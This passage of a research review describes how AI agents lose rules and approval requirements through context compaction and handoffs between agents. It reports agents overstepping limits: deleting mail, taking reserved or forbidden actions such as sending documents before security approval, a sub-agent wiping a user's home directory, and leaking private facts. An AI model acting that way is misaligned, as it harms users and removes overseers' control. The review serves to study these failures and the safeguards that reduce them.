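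Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. An agent can learn these rules only from its instructions. Their violation rate rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not disclosing a social security number.

Chen also had some models continue from summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke organisation-specific rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them 47% of the time with its own summaries and 7% of the time with GLM-5.1's. Each combination had only 15 runs, but the differences are large and suggest that the quality of the summary matters more than which model receives it.

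Chen set tight limits on summary length, and the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23% as the limit dropped from 300 words to 15. The 30% figure may therefore be too high for agents that write longer summaries.

### Stronger models and steady scores

Salle and colleagues tested more capable models on real long jobs from three benchmarks. The agents had to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuild existing programs from scratch (ProgramBench) and train small language models (PostTrainBench). They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. A lower threshold leads to more compactions, and each one can lose information.

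The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose windows hold about a million tokens, barely changed across compaction thresholds. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and did as well as when it compacted twice. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The study ran each task twice per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

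In one variant, the software saved the complete history to a file and gave the agent the file's location. This made no real difference to the two models with large context windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) uses tasks that an agent had completed without compaction. After compaction, the agent succeeded on 68.5% of them with the best summariser and 56.7% on average across summarisers. Part of this drop may be due to chance, since an agent that solves a hard task once won't always solve it again. But some failures involved errors that look like poor handoffs, such as reopening a question the agent had already settled or losing track of a resource it had found. The four best summarisers all failed on 32% of office-style tasks but only 7% of coding tasks.

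### Rules lost from the summary

ProgramBench gives agents three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the first message. Salle and colleagues checked how many of them each summary still contained. On average, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65.

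The agent writes each summary from the last one, so a lost rule stays lost. But models that compacted more often also dropped more rules at each compaction:

| Model | Compactions per run at the lowest threshold | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 2.73 |

Few Claude runs reached a tenth compaction, so the later averages come mostly from the two GPT models. This change in the mix of models probably explains part of the rise.

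The researchers then looked at 44 real sessions in which people worked with a commercial coding agent. They extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81%, far more than the 17% in Wang's experiments. The largest group of instructions described what to build, and the summaries dropped only 6% of those, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A second model judged the same summaries more strictly, finding that they kept 75.5% of the instructions overall, but it found the same pattern.

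### Why progress survives and rules don't

A coding agent's progress is mostly recorded in its files, so if a summary omits a function that the agent wrote an hour ago, the agent can open the file and find it. But if the summary omits an instruction such as "don't touch the payment code", the agent can't recover it from the files, because following the instruction leaves no trace there.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without the rules, but it needs them to continue correctly. The researchers prompted the models to include constraints that should persist, but the models still left them out.

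Most benchmarks don't detect this loss because they score the finished product. The goal also stays fixed, no user changes the instructions halfway, and the agent can reread its files. An agent that has forgotten a rule against copying may score as well as one that remembers it, or better. When Salle and colleagues gave a zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell as compactions accumulated, while the ordinary scores stayed flat. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule.

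A drop in an agent's score wouldn't show which compaction caused it. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) argues that finding the cause requires comparing, at each point, how the agent continues from the same moment with and without compaction.

### How often a lost rule becomes a broken one

Salle and colleagues also checked whether agents broke rules more often when the summary had dropped them. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, the figures were 29% (7 of 24) and 19% (26 of 137), counting only instructions that became relevant again. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, so lost instructions can't explain those violations.

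This is much weaker than Chen's result, in which agents broke 40% of dropped rules and none of the surviving ones in a sample of 81 runs, probably mainly because Chen always followed the compaction with a request to do the forbidden thing. In ordinary work that request may never come, and half of the instructions dropped from the real sessions never became relevant again. Chen's figure is the better guide to what happens when an agent is asked to break a forgotten rule, and Salle's to how often that happens in a typical session.

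### Newer models and changes by developers

None of these experiments on lost rules included the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) tested those two, along with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a system where the model decides when to compact its context and can retrieve what it has archived. The models later retrieved archived material after at least 3.5% to 18.6% of compactions, depending on the model. They can therefore sometimes detect that they need archived material, but a model that retrieves a file because its next step requires it may never detect that a prohibition is missing.

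Larger context windows postpone the problem, but longer jobs will fill them too. Several of Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, which might have held Yue's inbox. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that users still meet the problem in everyday coding, when compaction loses preferences they stated earlier.

Some newer designs keep the user's request word for word instead of summarizing it. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains an agent to choose when to compact and keeps the original task unchanged. *RECAP* (2026) also keeps the task prompt unchanged, along with the agent's latest action and its result. Either design would have preserved the three ProgramBench rules but could still lose an instruction that arrives later. Yue's request to check this inbox "too" sounds like such an instruction.

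Rules last longer when they are stored where the software reloads them. Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which agent software often preserves. Violations rose by 50 points when the user gave the rule in conversation and by 45 when the rule was an entry in the agent's memory. After the deletions, Yue's agent told her that it had saved the approval requirement to its memory as a hard rule. That helps only if the software reloads the entry after each compaction.

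After Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts a conversation into a summary, it reloads the project's main instruction file and up to five recently changed files. Anthropic warns in its documentation that rules attached to particular folders or file types are lost when the conversation is summarized, and advises moving any rule that must persist into the main file. Users can tell the agent what a summary should focus on.

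A model may still break a rule after the rule is reloaded, as the 13 sessions with a restated instruction showed. Anthropic recommends using a hook when an action must be blocked whatever the model decides. A hook is code that runs before the agent uses a tool and can refuse the request. A hook on the delete tool would have stopped every unauthorised deletion in Wang's inbox. A hook for "pause for review between phases" is harder to write, because no single tool call breaks that instruction.

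## AI agents that take over unfinished work from other agents

An agent that takes over another agent's unfinished work may get only the files as the last agent left them, without a summary like the one an agent uses to continue its own work after compaction.

### Taking over half-finished code

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted AI agents partway through fixing software bugs and had other agents finish the job. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that uses tests to check each fix. They stopped the first agent at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. All 75 jobs reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, for a total of 181 interruptions.

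The receiver always got the bug report and the code as it stood. KC and Budathoki varied what else it got:

- **Files alone.** The receiver got nothing more.
- **Full record.** It got every command, edit and output up to the interruption.
- **Free note.** It got a summary that the sender's model had written from the record.
- **Structured note.** It got a form with fixed fields. Software filled in facts from the logs, such as which files had changed and how the last test went. The model filled in the rest, including what remained uncertain and what to do next.

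The sender was a Qwen model, and the receivers were Qwen, Gemma and Devstral models. All three are small enough to run on the researchers' own machines.

| Receiver | Files alone | Full record | Free note | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, median steps | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma, median steps | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral, median steps | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Qwen, tasks solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
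| Gemma, tasks solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral, tasks solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Giving the receiving agent any context beyond the files cut the median number of steps by 20% to 59%. An agent with only the files had to work out why the code had changed and repeat tests that the sender had already run. It needed the most steps when it took over after a failed test, because the files don't show which test failed or what the sender was trying to fix.

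The median opening prompt was 87,000 characters with the full record, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of note. Receiving agents still processed less text over the whole job than those given only the files, because they took fewer steps. This comparison excludes the processing needed to write the notes.

The share of tasks solved rose less. The full record produced statistically significant gains for all three receivers, but the gains from notes for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance.

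Notes clearly helped Devstral, mostly by stopping it from breaking finished work. At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the code already passed the benchmark's tests. Devstral left 14 of those 61 jobs broken when it had only the files, and one when it also had a free note. On the 110 jobs that were simply unfinished, the free note raised the number it completed only from 15 to 18.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark as flawed, after an OpenAI audit found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct fixes. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Bad tests affect all four conditions, so they distort the solved rates more than the differences between conditions. But a model that memorized a fix in training needs a handoff less, which could hide some of the handoff's benefit.

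The saving in steps is better supported. KC and Budathoki repeated the experiment with each model as the sender, and the full record reduced the median number of steps in all nine pairings. They didn't test larger models, which might rediscover the missing information with less work or make better use of a note.

### What a form caught and missed

Structured notes did about as well as free ones overall, but which did better seemed to depend on when the interruption came. All three receivers solved more tasks with free notes when it came before any test, and more with structured notes when it came just after the first test result. In the latter case, Devstral solved 51% of tasks with a structured note and 45% with a free one. The structured form has a line for the latest test, which is most useful when there is a test to report. The differences are small, though, and each comparison is based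 on 75 interruptions.

The structured note did better in some cases and worse in others. On a bug in Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, only the receiver with the structured note succeeded. The note identified the bug, named the relevant test and marked the partial fix as uncertain. On a bug in pytest, a testing tool, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the receiver who got it failed. The receivers with the full record or the free note succeeded.

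Receiving agents sometimes trusted a note too much and continued an unproductive approach, even though KC and Budathoki had told them to treat the notes as historical evidence and check important claims against the code.

### Worlds with hidden rules

When a handoff note lacks something useful, the sender may have left it out or may never have known it. Researchers can't easily tell which on real coding tasks, but they can in the 56 small text-based worlds that Liu built.

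Each world is a program with hidden rules. The agent isn't told the goal. It reads a screen, types a few short actions and sees what happens. A life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. The score is the number of progress marks the agent reached, from zero to five. Everything in the worlds has a made-up name, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

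Each world's rules fit in a designer's note of at most 300 characters. The weakest of the six models Liu tested reached the goal in 96% of lives with that note and 0.6% without it. Liu also split the rules into 323 facts so that a model could grade any note fact by fact.

Each life starts from a different position, so repeating the moves that won one life almost never wins another. A note is therefore useful only if it states something that is true in every life.

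### Two dials, two buttons and four lamps

In one of these worlds, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. The agent wins after four completions.

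Suppose several agents play this world in turn. Each plays one life and leaves a 300-character note, which is all the next agent sees. In this invented run, "off" means 0, "dim" 1, "bright" 2 and "blinking" 3, and every agent happens to make the extra move.

| Life | Lamps | Dials | Result | New line in the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dim, blinking | 0, 0 | Everything stops | "Be quick after the first button." |
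| 2 | off, bright | 0, 2 | Operation completed | "Set the dials to 0 and 2." |
| 3 | blinking, dim | 0, 2 | Everything stops | "0 and 2 doesn't always work." |

An agent that had lived through all three lives could notice that the dials matched the lamps only in life 2, and could test the idea in life 4. The third agent in the chain can't do this, because it knows that dial settings 0 and 2 worked once but not that the lamps were off and bright at the time. The second agent left that out because nothing in its own life suggested that the lamps mattered, so the evidence is gone by the time they look important.

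The notes in Liu's experiment show the same pattern. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol's chain collected guesses about what had ended each life. When the writer of each note could also read the record of all earlier lives, it found the rule.

### Six conditions

Liu compared six arrangements, most of which differ from the next by one change:

| Condition | What the player receives | What the writer of the note can see |
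|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Oracle | The designer's note | No note |
| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The same, plus the record of all earlier lives |
| Record relay | The record of all earlier lives | No note |
| Memory | Everything, because one agent plays all eight lives | No note |

Solo and Oracle show how an agent does when it knows nothing and when it knows all the rules. The other four each run for eight lives, and Liu averaged the scores over lives 5 to 8. Let M, F, C and R stand for the average scores under Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay. The loss from handing off by notes is M − R, which splits into three parts:

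M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

M − F is the loss from changing the agent, since both conditions have the full history and only F has a new agent each time. F − C is the loss from shortening that history to 300 characters once. C − R is the loss from writing each note from the previous note instead of from the record.

### Summaries of summaries

All six models learned less in a relay than alone. After eight lives, a chain had progressed about as far as a single agent had after four, or after 2.5 to 3 for two of the weaker models. The loss was 19% to 48% of what the single agent had gained from its history.

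Liu measured the three parts on the ten worlds where each of three models lost most. The figures are in marks out of five.

| Model | Changing the agent | Shortening once | Shortening repeatedly | Share of the loss recovered by writing from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

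Changing the agent caused no measurable loss in performance when the new agent got the whole record. Astra's new agents did slightly better than the one that had played every life. The two stronger models' performance fell most when each note was written from the previous one. Terra's performance fell at least as much when the record was shortened even once, probably because a weaker model is worse at summarising a long record.

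The 70% and 82% recovery rates come from worlds that Liu chose because the loss there was large. Some of those losses were probably due to bad luck in the relay runs, which would exaggerate the recovery. Across all 56 worlds, Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or 61%.

The notes help explain why. If one of Sol's relay notes included a fact correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time, but if a fact was missing, the next note added it only 14% of the time. On 12 worlds, including the ten with the largest losses, Sol's later notes in the relay correctly included 24% of the facts, compared with 47% when the writer could see the record.

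Sol lost almost nothing on worlds that a single agent could solve within two lives, and about a full mark on those that took more than four lives or that it never solved. Weaker models lost most on easier worlds, because they learned too little from the hard ones to have much to pass on. A better model would therefore still have the problem, but on harder tasks.

### Longer notes and stricter instructions

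Changing the writer's instructions did little to help. Liu asked Sol to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. On Sol's ten worst worlds, the ledger scored 1.57 and an ordinary relay note scored 1.65. At 600 characters, the ledger scored 1.95 and the ordinary note 2.48. In the invented run, a ledger might have listed "0 and 2" as ruled out, which is worse than leaving them out.

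Sol's score rose from 1.65 to 3.83 when the note limit increased from 300 to 1,500 characters, probably because the writer had room to include observations it couldn't yet explain, such as what the lamps had shown. Increasing the limit to 3,000 characters did not raise the score further. With the full record, Sol scored 3.47 in only 300 characters.

Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agent's context and showing it to whoever writes the next summary. The typed sheet in the nursing simulation worked for a similar reason. But the record of eight lives in a tiny world is short, and the record of a week's programming may be too long to read at once. The writer would then have to choose which parts to read, and might skip some that later turn out to matter.

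This is compatible with Salle and colleagues' finding that their agents didn't benefit from a saved copy of their history, because those agents had to decide to look at it, while Liu's writers had the record in front of them.

Liu's worlds are artificial, and the size of the loss may be very different in real work. Liu hasn't published the code, so other researchers would have to rebuild the worlds to check the result.

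### Why people's chains did better

Liu based the design on a human experiment by Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), reported in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. Ten chains of eight people played ten unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives per game and then left a message for the next player. They could edit the message they had received, and part of their bonus depended on how well the next player did.

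The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average person playing alone with unlimited lives, and took about the same number of lives to get there. Players who did badly changed the message less, so it survived and the chain often recovered with the next player.

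Nobody has tested people on Liu's worlds, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Most likely, the tasks were different. Each person in a chain started the same game from its first level, so a message could pass on a route as well as a rule. Liu's agents met a new position every time, and many of the rules took more than one life to work out. People may also have had more room to write, since their median message grew from two sentences to six, which could easily exceed 300 characters.

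Editing the inherited note seems less important. When Liu asked Sol to edit it instead of writing a new one, the score rose only from 1.65 to 1.98.

The comparison with lone players is also loose. Tessler and colleagues took the lone players' results from an earlier study, which recruited people on a different website and paid them less. The lone players also resumed from the level where they had died, while each new person in a chain had to start over. That probably made the game harder for the chains, so their performance is impressive, but it doesn't precisely measure how much information the messages lost.

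### What orchestrators leave out

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job among other agents, called sub-agents. Unlike Liu's note-writers, an orchestrator may already have a fact its sub-agent needs and still fail to pass it on.

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can build working AI agents for businesses. In their own software, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and plans the work, and a sub-agent writes the code. The sub-agent sees only what the orchestrator writes in each request, plus any files already in the workspace.

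According to its instructions, the orchestrator would receive attached documents in a field named "file_data". In 29 of 126 builds on the three tasks with attachments, it never passed this name on. In one build of a contract-review program, the orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.8, told the sub-agent that the document text "is whatever is in the input". The sub-agent wrote code that looked for fields named "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished program never read any contracts.

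Of the 29 omissions, 24 occurred in the contract-review task, whose specification had no separate section on the input format. In that task, builds with the omission scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the models, since weaker ones omitted the name more often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never omitted it in 18 builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B omitted it in 8 of 18.

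Srivastava and colleagues found no omissions in 166 builds on the other four tasks, but this is only weak evidence that those handoffs went well. They counted only missing field names, because a name either appears in a request or doesn't. They checked no fields in three of the four tasks, and in the fourth they checked only the names used in the program's replies. An orchestrator could have left out the customer's answers or a business rule in any of these builds without affecting the count.

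When Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran in their makers' own coding software, which doesn't force this split between orchestrator and sub-agent, none of their builds failed to read attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the sub-agent the specification as a file, so it no longer depends on the orchestrator's paraphrase. A fixed form with a line for the exact input format could also work, because the orchestrator knows what to write there. Liu's ledger had headings too, but its writers hadn't yet worked out what belonged under them.

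### Evidence that disappears along the way

Information can also get lost before any agent can pass it on. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, tracked evidence through an agent that searches operating-system logs for the cause of computer faults. The agent divides the search among several workers, and a final stage writes the verdict.

They identified five points where evidence can drop out:

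1. **Between a tool and the model.** The software cut 34% of tool results before the model saw them.
2. **While a worker is searching.** In a set of 554 workers, 51% stopped at exactly their limit on steps, so some may not have finished.
3. **Between one step and the next.** The software drops older history. Keeping more of it nearly doubled the amount of text the model processed in the one comparison they made.
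4. **Between a worker and the final stage.** Of the 554 workers, 98 passed on nothing.
5. **Between one job and the next.** The researchers deliberately turned off memory between jobs, so they did not measure this loss.

The software cut long tool results even though the context window was never more than 6% full. It kept the start of each long result and discarded the rest. In the shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. The agent found 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the list that usually reached the model, and 0 to 24 when it was in the other.

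This doesn't prove that the cuts caused the wrong answers, since the second kind of fault may be harder to find. Sehgal and colleagues tested the effect of the cuts by reintroducing them and holding everything else fixed. With the cuts, the agent identified the faulty process in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without them, but its median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. The faulty process was the busiest one in the log, so the agent could find it another way.

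A later test used a real recording with a less conspicuous culprit. The agent was right in 3 of 6 runs without the cuts and in none of 5 with them. This is consistent with missing evidence causing errors when the agent has no other way to find it, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Workers that report nothing are harder to detect. The final stage treats a missing report as "nothing found", much as the night supervisor at Continental Express did with the blank job card. But the worker may have found something and not reported it, or run out of steps before it finished looking. In their repaired version, Sehgal and colleagues made the software pass on findings automatically. Another remedy comes from I-PASS, which requires a sender with nothing to add to say so. If workers had to report either "searched everything, found nothing" or "ran out of steps", the final stage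 could tell the two apart.

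## Approval requirements that turn into advice between AI agents

An AI agent can read in a handoff note that an approval is missing, acknowledge it, and go ahead anyway. The note still mentions the rule, whereas compaction often drops a user's rule from the summary altogether. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for a safety rule losing its force as agents pass work along, even if it still appears in the prompt or the summary. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published an experiment that measured how often this happens to blockers, which are unmet conditions that forbid an action until somebody resolves them.

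### A vendor summary without security approval

In one of their examples, a company wants to share a redacted vendor summary with outsiders before a deadline. The summary still describes controls that aren't public, so it needs approval from a security review, which nobody has given. The work passes through three steps:

1. A reviewer agent reads the full record and correctly reports that the approval is missing.
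2. A second step writes the handoff note. It calls the approval "a formality that will be completed after" and says it shouldn't hold up the deadline.
3. An acting agent reads the note, acknowledges that the approval is missing, and asks to send the summary.

No change between the first step and the last would have permitted sending. The acting agent couldn't check this because it saw the note, the goal and some context, but not the company's policy or the approval status.

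Sun and colleagues describe a blocker by four fields:

| Field | Vendor summary |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send |
| Unmet condition | The security review has not approved sharing it |
| Who can resolve it | Whoever runs the security review |
| What to do meanwhile | Request approval |

An agent that writes "security approval is still outstanding" instead of "do not send until security approves" reports the missing approval but leaves out the requirement to wait for it.

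### What weakened the blockers

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The tasks included exporting customer data, changing audit logs and sharing restricted documents. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, so any later failure came from the handoff or from the acting agent. The researchers varied the pressure on whoever wrote the note. Some of the results were:

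| How the blocker was passed on | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with all four fields | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for someone else to own | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that kept the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Placed after an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Amid repeated claims of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Alongside a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

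Repeated compression damaged more notes than leaving the approval to someone else did, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions. This is probably because a note with gaps doesn't necessarily give the agent permission, whereas a note that leaves the approval for later indicates that the work can go on. About 46% of the compressed notes also still contained the safe alternative, so the agent had something else to do.

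### Repairing the note or checking before acting

The researchers then ran 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, through the acting step with and without repairs. Without repairs, the agent chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. With all four fields restored, it never did, and the share of runs in which it recognised the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

A separate test, with 64 newly written notes for each repair, shows how much each field contributes:

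| Added to the note | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Unmet condition | 73.4% |
| Who can resolve it | 21.9% |
| What to do meanwhile | 10.9% |
| Stop status | 0% |

Telling the agent which approval was missing barely helped. The stop status prevented every forbidden action, but a stop status alone doesn't specify whom to ask or when the agent may continue.

Sun and colleagues also left the 64 notes unchanged and changed the acting agent's instructions instead. Asking it to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and stricter instructions cut them to zero. These versions also showed the agent the proposed action and the safe alternatives, so the instructions may not explain the whole reduction.

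The notes were as bad as before, with the blocker weakened or lost in 95.3% of them, but the outcome didn't reveal the damage. If another agent later used the same note to plan a second mailing, without the instruction to check, it would have no reason to wait. Damage can also go unnoticed when no agent is told to check, because a weakened blocker doesn't always lead to a forbidden action. In another test, a light summary weakened the blocker in a quarter of 48 episodes and never led to a forbidden action. An ordinary two-step handoff weakened it in all 48 and led to the action in 54%.

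A repaired note protects everyone who reads it later, whereas a check before acting protects only that action. It makes sense to use both for irreversible actions, such as sending a document to outsiders. However, the researchers repaired the notes using the original record, which the acting agent couldn't see, so a real system would need some way to consult that record.

### Why these are not real-world rates

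The researchers told the acting agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it. Once the note called the approval a formality, these instructions implied that the agent should send the summary. The 60.8% figure therefore partly measures obedience to those instructions. A mild instruction to check had a large effect, which suggests that a more cautious agent would do much better.

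That objection doesn't apply to the weakening of the notes, which happened before the acting agent read them. But the researchers designed each condition to put pressure on the blocker. The 76.7% is how often notes failed when the approval was left to someone else, but we don't know how often that happens in a real company. The tasks were synthetic, with a short list of possible actions and permissions that never changed.

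In the tests of repeated compression, existing plans and low-risk claims, one model wrote every stage and the final note in a single response, whereas separate agents might have asked questions or introduced new errors. A small test with real multi-agent software produced a similar pattern. Leaving the approval to someone else weakened the blocker in six of eight runs on one platform and five of eight on another, and the forbidden action occurred in the same number of runs on each.

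The measurement of damage is fairly reliable. The main checker relied partly on judgements supplied with the notes, so Sun and colleagues had five other models grade 240 notes with the experimental condition hidden. The majority verdict matched the checker's 93% of the time on whether a note still conveyed the restriction, but only 65% of the time on whether it named someone with authority.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Across all conditions, including those that passed the blocker on directly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning had 70% of its blockers weakened, compared with 16% for Qwen3.5-397B. GPT-5.4-mini had 23% weakened but never took a forbidden action. A company using such a model could see no violations and discover the weakened blockers only after switching to another model.

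### The same problem with a stronger lead agent

No other group seems to have repeated this experiment, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *MasDrift*. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for work to be prepared but reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent has to draft a referral letter and has a tool that can fax it, but the user hasn't approved sending it.

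Across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in an average of 0.4% of tasks. The rate was 11.7% when a lead agent divided the work among others, although these teams also completed more tasks. With three levels of hierarchy, it reached 19.8%. Adding agents wasn't enough to raise the rate this much, since networks of equal agents stayed below 1%. More than 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff, where the lead agent restated the task.

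How often teams took reserved actions depended heavily on which models they combined. Averaged over the four hierarchies, teams made up entirely of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks, though their handoffs weakened or dropped the user's restriction in nearly half. When Sol led and the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, handoffs weakened or dropped the restriction about as often, but reserved actions rose to 24.9%. Nano-only teams took them in about 9% of tasks. In the all-Sol teams, the workers had apparently avoided reserved actions without being told to, which hid the bad handoffs. Companies have a financial reason to build the mixed team, because the cheaper model does most of the processing.

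Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, a separate agent read the user's original request and wrote a rule for each tool. The system kept these rules outside the chain of handoffs and checked every action against them. This reduced unauthorised actions in every configuration but lowered the share of completed tasks by 1.6 percentage points overall. In the other, agents passed the rules along with the work and could tighten but not loosen them. This eliminated unauthorised actions, but agents tightened the rules so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks needed. Passing rules along with the work is therefore not enough if each agent can rewrite them.

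These results are also limited because the tasks were synthetic and another model judged whether each restriction had survived. Xu and colleagues also mention a real incident from July 2026, in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. They report that OpenAI confirmed the incident and traced it to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the request had never authorised. The incident shows that delegated work can exceed what a user asked for, but not whether a handoff weakened the limit, because their account doesn't include what the lead agent told the sub-agent.

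### Vague limits and lost exceptions

Even when a limit reaches the receiving agent, its wording affects how well the agent follows it. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave agents private facts, such as a colleague's immigration appointment, and had them write for an audience that shouldn't learn those facts. GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in 44 of 48 outputs when the handoff included no limit, 35 with "use discretion", 6 with "please consider not disclosing" and 2 with "do not disclose". A stricter count that included paraphrases found more leaks but the same pattern.

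Summaries also lost these limits more often than they lost facts. When the researchers capped handoffs at 25 words, three models dropped between 25% and 39% of the limits entirely but none of the facts needed for the task. A form that listed who was allowed to know each fact stopped the leaks in GPT-5-mini, but when the researchers reversed the entries, the model leaked again in 44 of 48 outputs.

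Leaks were sometimes less frequent in longer chains because later notes had lost both the private fact and the limit on sharing it.

Losing information can also make agents too strict. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested agents that check bank customers. In one task, a customer's name matches that of a politically exposed person (someone whose public position calls for extra checks), but the date of birth and nationality show that they are different people. A team built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost this finding in 14 of the 16 runs that had discovered it, so the agent making the decision escalated the case unnecessarily. Across the comparable tasks, the stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 18 facts and Qwen lost 22 of 26, but these counts are small. Handoffs therefore need to pass on the reason a blocker no longer applies as reliably as the blocker itself.

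### A duty that belongs to nobody in particular

Leaving the approval for someone else to handle caused the most forbidden actions in the main experiment. People have the same difficulty, as when the evening mechanic's message was lost at Continental Express.

One explanation from psychology is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible for acting when several people could act. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a related finding, social loafing, in which people put in less effort as their team grows. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) formally defines a way of making decisions as allowing diffusion if more than one party can be responsible for the same outcome. Each party can then blame another, which the paper calls a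 "circle of blame". An approval "to be completed later" makes this worse because the note doesn't name anyone who might be responsible.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this behaviour in teams of AI agents. A manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents, who had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than with a program written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

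In logs read by another model, Mythos teams were less likely than a single agent to test the assembled program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Across all the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That fits diffusion of responsibility, though it doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. Each coding agent had a module to write, and developers usually want agents to stay within their assigned task.

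The most reliable remedy was to name one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole team. Naming a safety lead without the written requirements helped with some models but not others. Several other remedies didn't reliably help, including having the agents review each other's work, making each of them personally responsible for safety, and requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

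On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos teams were only 3 points less safe than a single agent, and the logs accounted for less of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and didn't study missing approvals, so their result is indirect evidence about blockers. But it suggests that "who can resolve it" should name one party with the power to act, because telling every agent it was responsible didn't work.

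## Work that passes from a person to an AI agent and back

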